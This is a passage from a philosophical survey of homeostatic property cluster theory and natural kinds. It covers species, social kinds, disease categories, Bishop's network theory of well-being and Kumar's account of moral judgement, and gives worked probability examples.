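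Ereshefsky and Matthen also asked what makes several mechanisms belong to a single species. In a ring species, populations live in a chain around some obstacle. Neighbouring populations can interbreed, but those far apart in the chain cannot, and different barriers to breeding may operate in different places. Ereshefsky and Matthen thought that only a shared genealogy unites these mechanisms. Boyd could answer that genes still pass from neighbour to neighbour along the chain. But over many generations, passing on genes is much the same as descent, so this answer would bring his theory closer to theirs.

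In the 1970s Michael Ghiselin and David Hull drew a more radical conclusion from the importance of descent. They argued that a species is an individual extended in space and time, rather than a kind, and that a tiger is part of its species much as a cell is part of a body. Wilson and colleagues objected that the parts of a body are next to one another and affect one another, while many members of a species live far apart and never interact. They added that biologists also generalise about predators and about the molecules that help cells to build proteins. The world's predators neither form one large individual nor share an inner essence. So even if Ghiselin and Hull were right about species, biologists would still need an account of kinds like these.

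### Devitt's defence of inner essences

Ingo Brigandt argued in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* that no internal feature of an organism can define its species. Michael Devitt rejected this widely held view in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008). He began with generalisations that naturalists rely on, such as that Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African rhinoceroses have two. Natural selection and ancestry help to explain how this difference arose, but they can affect a calf born today only through something inside it that makes its horn or horns grow. Devitt concluded that the essence of a species is at least partly a set of inner, mostly genetic properties.

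Devitt thought that biologists who define species by interbreeding or ancestry explain what makes a group a species and not, say, a subspecies or a genus, but do not explain what makes a particular animal an Indian rhinoceros. He also allowed an essence to be vague and to include a range of genetic properties, so the mutations and gradual changes that count against a single essential gene are less of a problem for him.

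This is the best argument for applying the model of water to living things, because it explains predictions about rhinoceroses the way chemists explain the yellow flame. It also provides a clear method for a new case, which is to examine what is inside the animal.

Ereshefsky and Barker were among those who rejected Devitt's argument in 2010. One reply is that the cause of an animal's traits need not be what makes it a member of its species. A hornless mutant calf would still be an Indian rhinoceros, just as the tiger cub that lost a typical gene would still be a tiger. Relations between animals also help to explain the generalisation, since shared ancestry and interbreeding give most Indian rhinoceroses similar genes. And if a species is a group of populations that interbreed, an animal presumably belongs to it by being part of one of those populations, so biologists' definitions do bear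 on Devitt's question.

Devitt was right that predictions about an animal depend heavily on its inner properties. But an essence that is vague and can vary between members looks much like Boyd's cluster without the outside mechanisms. Those mechanisms matter most when a population is changing, because they help biologists predict which inner properties its descendants will have.

### Kinds that depend on beliefs

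Hacking doubted that philosophers should extend the theory of natural kinds from species to social groups and roles. Boyd reports Hacking's argument that what belongs in many clusters is determined by people rather than by nature, and that these clusters usually include social properties. Hacking was especially concerned about feedback, through which experts partly create the divisions they describe. When experts classify people, those people may come to see themselves differently and change how they behave, and the experts may then change the classification.

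Boyd accepted that there is feedback between classifications and the people classified, but denied that it makes social kinds unreal. He thought nobody should believe the stronger claim that adopting a theory makes the world fit it without any causal process in between, whether the theory is about societies or atoms. On his view, classifications change people only through ordinary causes such as laws, schools and the way people treat one another. He called this principle the metaphysical innocence of social practice.

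Money shows how beliefs can be part of a homeostatic mechanism. In some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, prisoners used cigarettes as money. They priced food and clothes in cigarettes, saved cigarettes, and accepted them as payment even if they did not smoke. These properties occurred together because each prisoner expected others to accept cigarettes later. If the prisoners had lost this expectation, non-smokers would have refused cigarettes, and cigarettes would have stopped being money without any change in the tobacco.

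The prisoners could still be wrong about what was money. One could have insisted that only coins are money while accepting cigarettes for his bread every day. An economist could have discovered that cigarettes worked as money and predicted that prices would rise, as they did, when a large delivery of cigarettes arrived. To find out whether chocolate was money too, she would have checked whether prisoners accepted it in order to trade it again.

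Unlike cigarettes that are called money, people often react to what others call them. Suppose a school picks ten children at random and announces that they are gifted. Their teachers give them harder books, their parents pay for extra lessons, and the children begin to think of themselves as clever and work harder. Three years later they do better in exams than their classmates. The label "gifted" can now be used to predict exam results, which it could not when the school made its list.

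On Boyd's view, researchers can study this group like any other, as long as they include the label among the causes. If they leave it out, they may conclude that the children were always different, or expect the same success at a school where nobody knows about the list. The research itself may also change the result. If the parents learn that the school chose the names at random, they may stop paying for lessons, and the children's advantage may shrink. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether old generalisations still hold, which is not usually necessary for generalisations about the colour of a sodium flame.

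Boyd also considered the objection that feedback is so strong and so hard to trace that social knowledge is impossible. He replied that historians' present classifications cannot change what people did in the past, because causes do not work backwards. He admitted that the classifications people used at the time may have had effects that are hard to discover, but he thought that anyone who doubted every generalisation about, for instance, how unemployment affects wages would need a strong argument. This reply supports the possibility of social knowledge, but it does not show that any particular social category is a good one. Boyd mentioned "Jewish physics" as a term that critics might regard as pure ideology, with no real causal division behind it, and pointed out that such critics themselves rely on facts about how society works.

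### New cases of a value concept

Value concepts can also apply differently depending on whether we go by similarity, mechanism or history. Friends typically enjoy each other's company, confide in each other and help each other, usually because they care about each other. Suppose that a lonely man pays someone to listen to him, laugh at his jokes and visit him in hospital. She behaves like a friend, but she does it for the money and will leave if he loses his savings. He will call her a friend if he goes by similarity, but not if he goes by mechanism. Suppose also that two women were close at school but have not met for thirty years. They have little in common and rarely think about each other. Their history is their only reason to call themselves friends, but it may be enough for one to feel that she should go to the other's funeral.

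Biologists can choose between these guides by asking what they want to explain, and people who use a value concept also have to ask what they want it for. The lonely man should go by mechanism if he wants to know whom he can rely on, but the woman deciding about the funeral is not trying to predict anything. Studying the causes of friendship will help both understand their situations, but it will not tell her how much an old friendship should count.

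Feedback makes the choice harder, because applying a value word to something new can change that thing. If a law begins to count leaving a dog tied up all day as cruelty, some owners will stop doing it. Others will start to notice signs of distress that they used to ignore, and vets may begin to record them. Some of the evidence about whether to extend the word would therefore appear only after people had extended it, so they could not wait for all the evidence before deciding.

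## Which mechanisms matter, and whether a kind needs one, 2009 to 2026

Boyd held that people should classify an unfamiliar case partly by the mechanism that keeps its properties together. This requires knowing where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that the answers depend partly on what people want to know. If he was right, people who agree about all the facts can still sort the same cases into different kinds.

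### Lumping and splitting

Scientists often regroup things when they learn more about their causes. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give examples from psychiatry. Psychiatrists would have a reason to split schizophrenia into two disorders if they found that two mechanisms produce it, and to lump major and minor depression together if they found that one mechanism produces both. The new categories should improve prediction and treatment.

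Craver took a mechanism to be a set of parts organised so that together they do something none of them could do alone, as the parts of a heart pump blood. He argued that which parts belong to a mechanism depends on what we want to explain and is not settled by nature. A physiologist studying circulation will include the nerves that set the heart's pace but may leave out the lungs, while a doctor explaining a patient's shortness of breath may include both.

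People can also describe a mechanism in more or less detail. In enough detail, no two hearts work in exactly the same way, while in very little detail, a heart works like a bicycle pump. Craver argued that counting only the differences that affect what the heart does would not settle how much detail to use, because any difference people can detect has some effect, and whether an effect is too small to matter depends on their interests.

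Sorting cases of a condition by how they began sometimes gives different groups from sorting them by how the condition works now. People catch HIV through sex or through shared needles and end up with the same infection. In syphilis, the same bacterium can damage one patient's heart and another's brain many years after infection. Someone trying to prevent syphilis has a reason to group these patients together, because the same precautions would have protected them all, while a heart specialist has a reason to separate them.

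The same choice arises for value concepts. Suppose one man beats his dog because he enjoys its fear, and another lets his dog starve because he never thinks about it. An inspector looking for suffering animals can call both men cruel, but a court predicting whether they will harm other animals may need to distinguish between them, because enjoyment and indifference lead to different behaviour.

Craver also asked what makes two mechanisms the same type. On the usual reading of Boyd, two people's liver cells belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism maintains each person's cells. But if a further mechanism has to explain why these mechanisms are of the same type, the same question arises about that further mechanism. If they are of the same type because they have the same kinds of parts doing the same kinds of things, we need an account of those kinds.

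Many philosophers liked Boyd's theory because it seemed to make the boundaries between kinds depend on mechanisms rather than on people, and Craver's argument cast doubt on this. Boyd himself had never claimed that kinds are wholly independent of human purposes, and he had not always required a separate mechanism. Craver considered a version of the theory without mechanisms, in which a kind is whatever appears in correct causal generalisations. He rejected it because he thought it could not explain why kinds are so useful.

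### Stability instead of mechanisms

Matthew Slater dropped the mechanism requirement in *Natural Kindness* (2015), arguing that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cluster to be useful for prediction.

Slater used the thermostat in his guest room to show that having a homeostatic mechanism is not enough to guarantee stability. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the guests will complain even with a thermostat in the room. Slater imagined building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it failed, but then he would need to know what kept the robot working. The guests care about whether the temperature will stay steady.

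Slater used the two look-alike species of fruit fly to show that a kind does not need a mechanism. Biologists can treat the larger group that contains both species as a kind, although no exchange of genes keeps them alike. He thought that such species stay similar largely because nothing has disturbed the traits they inherited from a common ancestor. Slater was not convinced that inheritance itself is the mechanism, as a defender of Boyd might say, because inheritance also passes on the mutations that make species diverge. It would count as holding the traits together only when nothing else was pulling them apart.

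Selection can even work against a cluster that people rightly rely on. If selection favours the smallest and largest beaks in a bird species, it may eventually split the species in two, but a vet can still use what is known about the species to treat a bird today.

Some philosophers think that without a mechanism or an essence, a cluster would be like a run of luck. If a roulette wheel known to be fair lands on red fifty times, that is no reason to expect red on the next spin. Slater agreed that such luck does not support prediction, but he thought this was because the pattern is unstable. He quoted Peter Lipton, who had asked why a world in which essences hold clusters together should be easier to learn about than one in which the clusters' stability is a brute fact.

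Slater then defined what he called cliquish stability, which means that a kind's properties tend to occur together, even if its members don't always keep them. A protein, for example, loses its shape when heated. He compared a kind to a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be there, even if they all leave five minutes later.

In the definition, F is a cluster of properties, and F1, F2 and so on are sub-clusters, each with some but not all of the properties in F. To "have F" is to have a good many of its properties. F is cliquishly stable when, for everything x and for many of the sub-clusters:

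p □→ [(F1x ⇒ Fx) and (F2x ⇒ Fx) and ...]

The arrow ⇒ means "makes it probable that", and □→ means "if this were so, it would be the case that". The formula therefore means that if p were true, having F1 would still make it probable that a thing has F, and so would having F2. The same must hold for other suppositions q and r, and when people make several suppositions one after another. Slater put three conditions on the suppositions:

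- They are consistent with the probable connections themselves.
- They are consistent with the laws of nature.
- They are relevant to the inquiry.

Slater based this on Marc Lange's theory of natural laws and borrowed Lange's example to explain relevance. Anthropologists have believed that everyone of entirely Native American ancestry has blood type O or A, because the small band that first crossed from Siberia happened to include no one with the gene for type B. If a few other people had joined the band, the generalisation would be false. But that supposition is irrelevant to a doctor in an emergency room. She wants to know what would have happened if the transfusion had started sooner or the patient had received a different amount of saline, and the generalisation holds under suppositions like these.

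Slater's account therefore still depends on interests, because they guide the choice of suppositions. A cluster can be a natural kind for medicine but not for the study of evolution, and a cell type's properties may be stable in the body but not in a laboratory dish. Slater accepted this but pointed out that people can still be wrong, because once they have chosen a purpose, the world determines whether the properties cluster reliably enough to serve it.

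Slater doubted that his account could explain what kind words refer to, which is a more serious problem. Boyd had used one theory to explain both why predictions succeed and what a word applies to. Someone who adopts only Slater's account can learn which predictions about a new case to trust and still not know whether the old word applies to it.

### An example with five signs

A simple calculation shows how much people can predict from a cluster without knowing what causes it. Suppose that half the patients at a clinic have a disease. Each of five signs, such as a rash or a fever, occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The signs are otherwise independent, so among patients with the disease, those with a rash are no more likely than the others to have a fever.

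Before a nurse examines a patient, the chance of any given sign is 50%. Suppose she then finds three signs. A patient with the disease has all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a patient without it has them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Since half of all patients have the disease, this patient has it with probability 0.729 ÷ 0.730, or 99.9%. The chance of a fourth sign therefore rises to 89.9%.

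Few patients are hard to classify, because only 8.1% have two or three signs. Patients with four or five signs almost certainly have the disease, and those with one or none almost certainly do not.

At a second clinic, each sign also occurs in half the patients, but the five signs have unrelated causes. If a nurse finds three signs in a patient, each remaining sign is still 50% likely. All 32 combinations of signs are equally common, and 20 of them contain two or three signs, so 62.5% of patients are unclear cases.

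The nurse at the first clinic can make her prediction from records of which signs have occurred together. She does not need to know how the disease works, or even that there is one. The example supports Slater's main point.

The example also shows how a concept can stop working even though none of the properties behind it becomes rarer. Each sign is as common at one clinic as at the other. If some change in the world broke up a cluster in this way, people would still meet all the familiar properties, but in mixtures that used to be unusual. Past usage would then not settle most new cases.

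The nurse's records are much less useful somewhere new. Suppose she moves to a village where only one person in a thousand has the disease, though it produces the five signs at the same rates as before. If she finds three signs in a villager picked at random, the chance of a fourth is about 44%, but from the clinic's records alone she would expect about 90%. If she knew that a single disease made the signs occur together, and how rare it was in the village, she could work out the right figure.

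She also cannot tell from the records what will happen if she treats one of the signs. A cream that removes the rash may also cure the fever if the rash causes it, but will not affect the fever if an infection causes both, and the same records could come from either arrangement. So people can often manage without knowing the mechanism when the next case comes from the same source as earlier ones, but they need to know more about causes when a case comes from elsewhere or they want to change something. Decisions about re-extension usually concern these harder cases.

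### Causal networks and information

In 2018 Muhammad Ali Khalidi tried to explain kinds by their causal relations without relying on mechanisms. He proposed that natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks, where each node is a property or combination of properties and arrows run from causes to effects. On this view, gold is a kind because its atomic number, together with one of the mass numbers at which its atoms are stable, causes its density, melting point and colour under suitable conditions. The proposal covers chemical elements more easily than Boyd's theory does, because an atomic number is not a mechanism.

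Onishi and Serpico argued that Craver's problem recurs when someone draws the causal diagram. Suppose property A causes an effect when it occurs with either B or C. One person may draw a single node for "A with B or C", and another may draw separate nodes for "A with B" and "A with C". The two diagrams contain the same information but suggest different numbers of kinds. Similarly, one could treat gold as a kind and temperature as a background condition, or count gold at each temperature as a separate kind. Nobody would count kinds the second way, but the causal facts alone do not rule it out.

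Khalidi also distinguished a kind's core properties from the properties those core properties cause. Onishi and Serpico asked what this implies about thorium-234 produced by the decay of uranium-238. Since the thorium's properties come from that decay, they might all seem to be derived rather than core, in which case thorium would not be a kind. Khalidi could answer that he meant what causes thorium's properties now, not how the atom came to exist. But he would then be choosing between present workings and origin, the same choice Craver described for diseases.

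Benjamin Jantzen proposed in 2015 to group things by the changes that make no difference to how they behave. Chemists do something similar when they identify a substance by adding one reagent after another and seeing which ones have no effect. Onishi and Serpico doubted that this would work for people, who differ in their allergies and in many other reactions. If every difference counted, nearly everyone would be the only member of their kind, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

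Manolo Martínez, who explained how a queen ant and her workers can belong to one cluster, took an approach that does not require a causal diagram. In *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* he measured how much the presence of one property changes the probability of another. If P(F) is the ordinary probability of property F, and P(F given G) is its probability when G is present, then G carries this much information about the presence of F:

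log₂ [P(F given G) ÷ P(F)] bits

At the first clinic, finding one sign raises the probability of another from 50% to 82%, which gives 0.71 bits. At the second clinic, the probability does not change, which gives 0 bits.

Martínez used averages of such quantities to measure how criterial a property is, meaning how much it reveals about the rest of the cluster. Having wings is more criterial of birds than having eyes, because an animal with wings is much more likely to have a beak and feathers, while animals of all sorts have eyes. He suggested that averaging again over all the properties in the cluster could measure how natural a kind is.

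This version can also connect properties that occur at different times. Without treatment, AIDS typically appears about ten years after infection with HIV, so the two rarely occur at the same time, but an infection now makes AIDS in ten years more likely. Martínez still expected mechanisms to maintain the connections in biology, though he allowed that in physics there may be nothing further to explain them.

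The measure quantifies how strongly properties cluster, but the result depends on which properties people list. Listing "has a left wing" and "has a right wing" separately makes birds look more natural without adding any information about them. The measure also describes only current probabilities, so a high score does not show that the cluster will survive a change in conditions.

### Judging stability without its cause

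Slater's account requires people to judge whether a cluster would survive such changes. Kendig and Grey (2019), in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently of Their Metaphysics?*, argued that people cannot judge this without assumptions about what causes the cluster. They must decide which suppositions are relevant to its stability, and they usually do so based on what they believe about the cause.

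Kendig and Grey give the example of *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray linked race with IQ scores. Kendig and Grey argued that people who think this connection is stable falsely assume that shared genes cause both the traits used to classify people by race and their test results. Someone who assumes this has little reason to ask how the scores would change if the test-takers had gone to different schools or grown up in richer homes, and so overlooks conditions under which the connection might fail.

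Kendig and Grey's example of lichens is less convincing. Biologists long thought that a lichen consists of one fungus and one photosynthetic partner, but have since found that many lichens depend on a third organism. Kendig and Grey present this as a case of wrongly attributing stability. But lichens had a stable set of properties all along, and biologists were wrong only about what kept it stable. If anything, this supports Slater, because biologists learned a great deal about lichens while they had the wrong theory of what a lichen is.

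Kendig and Grey accepted part of Slater's account. They agreed that once people know a cluster is stable, they can explain why it is useful without mentioning its cause. They denied only that people can find out which clusters are stable without considering causes.

This seems right in most cases, but wide experience can partly take the place of knowing the cause. Long before anyone discovered vitamin C, sailors recognised scurvy by its bleeding gums, tiredness and reopened wounds, which they had seen together on many ships. They learned that lemon juice cured it. In the nineteenth century, however, the British navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. The signs still occurred together, but nobody could tell which features of the cure mattered without knowing the cause.

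Eduardo Martinez argued in *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds* (online 2022) that causes explain how medical researchers work and so belong in the account of kinds. For example, researchers reported in 2004 that lung tumours which shrank in response to gefitinib often had particular mutations in the gene for a growth-factor receptor. Two patients whose cancers seemed alike could therefore need different treatments. Slater could say that the researchers had simply found a narrower and more stable cluster, with the mutation as one of its properties, but they knew where to look for the mutation because the drug acts on that receptor.

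Slater had granted that the search for causes helps scientists find stable clusters, and denied only that causes belong in the definition of a kind. Onishi and Serpico thought this left out people's expectation that a property newly discovered in one member of a natural kind will probably be found in others. In 2013 biologists reported that young planthoppers, which are small jumping insects, have gears that synchronise their back legs. A biologist who finds the gears in one young planthopper can reasonably expect them in others, because such a complex structure is unlikely to be an accident. But if a kind is only a stable cluster of known properties, there is no evident reason for its members to share a property that nobody has looked for before.

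A follower of Slater could answer that complex organs found in one insect have nearly always turned up in others of its species, so past experience supports the expectation. Onishi and Serpico considered a similar reply, that stability across a larger group of insects might justify the prediction. They objected that this would not show whether the gears belong to the known kind or mark out a new one within the larger group. Similarly, the clinic nurse's records give her no reason to expect a sixth, unrecorded sign in patients with the other five, but she would have a reason if she knew that the disease attacks the organ that produces it.

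### Development and disease

A cluster can also change so much that we need to explain why its stages belong together. Molten gold and a gold ring have different properties, and Onishi and Serpico pointed out that the stability of each set of properties under its own conditions does not explain why both are gold. Explaining this requires describing how one state turns into the other.

Serpico and Guala (2025) treat kinds as paths of development. This suits the May beetle, whose stages belong together because each normally leads to the next. A biologist would then classify an unfamiliar grub by finding out what it grows into and what keeps its growth on that path. She would still have to decide how much detail to include in describing the path, since no two beetles grow exactly alike.

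In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Chloé de Canson (2026) defended the use of Boyd's theory in medicine. She argued that anyone who thinks diseases are natural kinds should also accept that an underlying mechanism defines each one, but she did not try to prove that they are natural kinds. This mechanism is the process that sustains the disease throughout its course, not the event that first caused it. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, but these are different diseases because different processes sustain them.

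De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis, whose cause Putnam had described in 1975 as still in dispute. Immune cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and the damaged nerves carry signals badly. If the damage is in the optic nerve, the patient may lose vision. The same process explains why brain scans show lesions, why drugs that suppress the immune system often help, and why disability tends to increase. She acknowledged that nobody yet understands how this process causes fatigue, which many patients find the worst symptom.

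Some medical conditions do not seem to have a mechanism. Low iron, for instance, is a state, not a process. De Canson answered that slightly low iron often has no further effects and is not a disease, but becomes part of one, anaemia, when the body can no longer make enough haemoglobin to carry oxygen. She did not count broken bones as diseases either, because doctors call them injuries. These replies make her claim more plausible by narrowing what "disease" covers, but they do not show that every useful medical category has a mechanism behind it. Her claim leaves out broken legs, for example, though a surgeon can predict a good deal about how one will heal.

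De Canson accepted part of Craver's argument. Most patients with multiple sclerosis have a form in which symptoms flare up and then ease. In her description, the body repairs some of the myelin in this form. In another form it does not, and the symptoms never ease. The two forms count as one disease if doctors describe the mechanism broadly and as two if they describe it in detail. She thought doctors did not need to choose between these groupings. They can group the patients together when explaining the immune attack to students and separate them when deciding on treatment.

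People can choose between broader and narrower groupings that the causes support, but they cannot create a disease by grouping patients as they like. According to de Canson, no purpose could make multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease, because no mechanism produces both of them and nothing else. This form of realism is enough for medicine, though it is weaker than many of Boyd's followers wanted.

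It may not be enough for value concepts. Doctors who set the boundaries of a disease differently mostly share the aim of helping patients, so they can switch between groupings without quarrelling. People who disagree about whether the man who starved his dog was cruel may not share an aim. One may want the word to pick out owners who deserve punishment, and another to pick out animals that need rescuing. They could agree fully on why each owner acted as he did and still disagree about what the word is for.

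## Well-being and moral judgement as candidate cluster kinds, 2000 to 2026

Philosophers and psychologists have looked hardest for clusters of properties and the mechanisms behind them in well-being and moral judgement. They have found less for concepts such as cruelty and courage, and some philosophers doubt there is anything to find.

### The network theory of well-being

A person's well-being is how well her life is going for her. Hedonists think it is the balance of her pleasure over her pain, and desire theorists think it depends on whether she gets what she would want if she were well informed. Michael Bishop proposed that well-being is a set of good things that cause one another, in *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012) and at greater length in his book *The Good Life* (2015).

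Bishop imagined a woman called Felicity who has a happy relationship, close friends, a successful career and a regular game of racquetball. Her success at work makes her more confident, and her confidence helps her succeed. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, which makes her a better friend. Bishop called such a set of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes a positive causal network. In his Brains Blog post *Feelin' Groovy*, he credited Boyd with the idea of a self-maintaining cluster and noted that a footnote in Boyd's 1988 essay had sketched a similar theory of well-being.

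A network is positive if relatively many of its states are of these sorts:

- feelings that are pleasant
- states that tend, in this network, to cause pleasant feelings
- states that the person values
- states that her culture values

Scrooge's wealth helps him get richer, but Bishop denied that a man who sullenly piles up money has well-being for that reason alone.

Bishop measured a network's strength by how long it would last and how many changes in circumstances it could survive. Having more friends or greater success usually strengthens a network, but not always. For example, very optimistic old people are more likely to become depressed after something terrible happens.

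Many people have some well-being without having a full network. Bishop imagined removing the links from a thriving woman's network one at a time. At some point nobody could say whether she still had a network, but the friendships and pleasures that remained would still make her life better. He called these remnants fragments, meaning states that could be significant links in a positive network for that particular person. Friendship is a fragment for most people, but not for a misanthrope who cannot thrive in anyone's company.

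The theory therefore gives a method for judging new cases. Suppose a prisoner makes a friend whom he knows only through letters. To find out whether this friendship adds to his well-being as others do, one would ask whether the letters cheer him up and give him confidence, and whether his better mood and confidence help him keep up the friendship. The answer depends on his temperament as well as the type of friendship.

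### The evidence for a network

Bishop drew most of his evidence from positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well. In laboratory experiments, people whom researchers had put in a good mood were more likely to start a conversation with a stranger and rated candidates in a simulated job interview more highly. Cheerful people also made a better impression on others, including people who saw them only on videotape. Bishop combined these findings into a diagram of friendship in which a path of arrows leads from each point to every other.

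He did not say how strong the arrows were, and many of them seem to be weak. He relied on a 1998 review by Kristina DeNeve and Harris Cooper, which combined earlier research on 137 personality traits. He described the link it found between being outgoing and being happy as quite strong, but the average correlations were between about 0.17 and 0.27, depending on how researchers had measured happiness. If half of all people were outgoing and half were cheerful, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of outgoing people were cheerful, compared with 40% of everyone else. In the earlier clinic example, the corresponding figures for any two signs of the disease were 82% and 18%.

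These correlations do not show which property causes the other, but studies that follow people over time are more informative. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae reported in 1980 that outgoing men tended to have more positive feelings ten years later. In 2005 Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener combined the results of 225 papers, some of which had tracked people over time. Happier people later did somewhat better at work, in their relationships and in their health, with average correlations of around 0.2.

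Experiments can test a single causal link more directly. In a trial reported in 2019, Rowan Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues randomly assigned 147 people either to act outgoing for a week or to follow other instructions. Acting outgoing increased positive feelings on average, but the more introverted participants gained less and felt more tired and less authentic. This fits Bishop's claim that the same state can belong to one person's network and not to another's.

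A network also needs causes that form a loop. In Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory, good moods widen the range of things people think of doing, which helps them gain skills and friends, which then improve their mood. Roth, Bencker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the validity of the broaden-and build theory of positive emotions*, noted that few studies had directly tested every part of this theory. They modelled how its parts were related in two samples of about 300 people each, but these relationships do not by themselves show what causes what.

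Treatment studies provide some evidence that positive feelings and thoughts reinforce each other. *Mindfulness training promotes upward spirals of positive affect and cognition* reports a trial that randomly assigned 130 people who had partly recovered from depression to mindfulness therapy or a waiting list. Researchers asked them about their feelings and thoughts many times over several days, both before and after. Therapy increased positive feelings and positive thoughts, and good feelings on one day predicted good feelings and thoughts on the next. However, the researchers randomised only the therapy, not people's moods, so something else, such as a pleasant week at work, could explain the connection between one day and the next.

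Another treatment for anxiety and depression is designed to increase positive feelings directly. *Network analyses of discrete emotions and social connectedness indicators* found that increases in patients' positive feelings predicted feeling closer to other people later, and that feeling closer predicted more positive feelings later. *The power of positivity*, a 2025 study of the same treatment, found weaker evidence for the second link. Friendship predicted more positive feelings later, but this result was only marginally significant after correction for the number of tests. Changes in loneliness did not significantly predict later feelings.

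Averages can also hide differences between people. *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, by Emorie Beck and three colleagues, examines whether satisfaction with parts of life, such as work or health, affects satisfaction with life as a whole, or the other way round. It uses surveys that, according to UC Davis, covered more than 40,000 people. Earth.com's *Where does happiness come from?* reports that between 41.4% and 50.8% of people showed mainly one-way influence. ScienceAlert reports that about a quarter showed mainly two-way influence, and that some showed no clear connection.

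This result is not a problem for Bishop, because he claimed only that people with well-being have a network. Satisfaction ratings also leave out most of what he included in these networks, such as traits and achievements. A better test would be whether the people with two-way influence were living better lives, and whether their satisfaction recovered faster after a setback.

Together, these studies make it likely that good feelings and good relationships support each other, at least for some people. They do not show that the larger network in Bishop's diagram exists in any one person. Agarwala and Felici argued that researchers mostly estimate how much various "drivers" affect well-being and rarely model the mechanisms behind those effects. A government could know that employment raises average well-being and still not know whether a particular job scheme would, because a dull job might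 not give people the friends or confidence that other jobs do.

### Networks that are not good for anyone

Misery can sustain itself too. A depressed man stops seeing his friends, becomes lonelier and feels worse, so he sees even less of them. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 3*, Byrd describes work that applies causal networks to depression and other forms of ill-being. Bishop avoids calling the man's cycle well-being because its states are neither pleasant nor valued. But then the list of positive states, not the network, separates a good life from a bad one, much as needs did in Boyd's theory of goodness.

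The list allows some troubling cases. A girl might belong to a sect that admires fasting. She values fasting, the others praise her for it, and the praise makes her happy and keeps her fasting. Bishop could point out that if she starves, her network will collapse. But if fasting only leaves her weak and often ill, the network might last for the rest of her life. He could then say that she would have a stronger network if she ate properly, but that is not obvious, since she might lose all her friends if she left the sect.

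Lang (2017) argued in *The Network Theory of Well-Being, Revamped* that the network theory needs another condition. In *Philosophical Counseling and the Network Theory of Well-Being* (2018), on the Blog of the APA, she gave the example of the American soldiers who killed about five hundred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Many of the soldiers delighted in the killing, and their sergeant praised them. She also imagined George, who is happy with his new job and new friends until he takes cocaine at one of their parties and has a heart attack.

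Lang proposed that well-being requires a positive network that is "holistically authentic". This means that the values behind a person's main projects are not blatantly immoral, and that the person would still endorse those projects and actions if they were better informed. She reports that Bishop, who supervised her dissertation, came to agree with her.

Her examples are not equally convincing. Bishop's original theory can handle George's case, because a heart attack badly damages his network. The soldiers are a harder case, but many philosophers would say that what they did was evil and deny that this settles how well their lives went for them. Lang's information condition helps more with the case of the fasting girl. If she would give up fasting once she knew what it was doing to her, her network is not authentic. If she would carry on, Lang's version doesn't rule out her network either,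 unless the sect's values are blatantly immoral.

Another difficulty is that a strong network need not be the best one to have. Suppose a retired man does a crossword in the same café every morning and would stay content doing it through almost any misfortune. A singer has a happy marriage, devoted friends and work she loves, but all of them depend on her voice. Most people would say that she has more well-being, at least until she loses her voice. If a network's strength depends on what it can survive, the theory seems to imply that the man has more.

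Bishop also considered a man who has all the good things in a network only because a demon keeps sending them to him at random. He replied that the man has a high level of well-being because he has many fragments. This seems right, but it reduces the network's role in the theory. A network helps to explain why good things last and which things can be good for a person, but a life can apparently go well without one.

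The reviewer of Bishop's *The Good Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews welcomed its theory as one of the most important advances in the field for decades, but asked why anyone should care about networks. Hedonists, by contrast, can appeal to people's sense that pleasure matters. Bishop argued that his theory matches common sense about as well as its rivals and explains psychologists' findings better. But the fact that psychologists study something else does not obviously make parents mistaken in wanting their child to flourish as Aristotle described.

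In *The Normative and the Descriptive*, on The Brains Blog, Bishop replied that if well-being is a positive network, and well-being is valuable for the person who has it, then positive networks are valuable for the people who have them. He added that normal people already want lives full of things they enjoy and value, and that a theory does not have to persuade a psychopath. The argument is valid, but someone who is sure that the girl's fasting is not good for her can reject its conclusion and infer that well-being is not just a positive network.

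Looking for one cluster behind every use of "well-being" may also be a mistake. Alexandrova's *Is there a single concept of well-being?* describes a debate between psychologists who measured how people felt from moment to moment and others who asked them to judge their lives as a whole. The two methods could even give different results for how painful a medical procedure had been. Polly Mitchell and Alexandrova argued in 2021 that there are several legitimate concepts of well-being for different settings, and that these share no essence. Miller (2022), in *Well-being Monism Defended*, answered that the network theory can accommodate this variety, since different questionnaires could measure different parts of the same network. This reply works only if the parts are connected, and the evidence for that is still patchy.

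### Moral judgement as a mental kind

In 2015 the philosopher Victor Kumar argued that moral judgement is a natural kind. His claim was about what goes on in people's minds when they judge something right or wrong. He held that people who judge an act morally wrong typically think of its wrongness as having four features:

- It is serious.
- It is general, so the act would be wrong in other places too.
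- It does not depend on authority, so the act would be wrong even if a teacher or a government allowed it.
- It is objective, so if two people disagree about the act, at least one of them is mistaken.

Most people think that hitting a classmate is wrong even if the headteacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is fine with the headteacher's permission. Kumar treated the features of moral judgement as a cluster, so a judgement that lacks one of them can still be a moral judgement.

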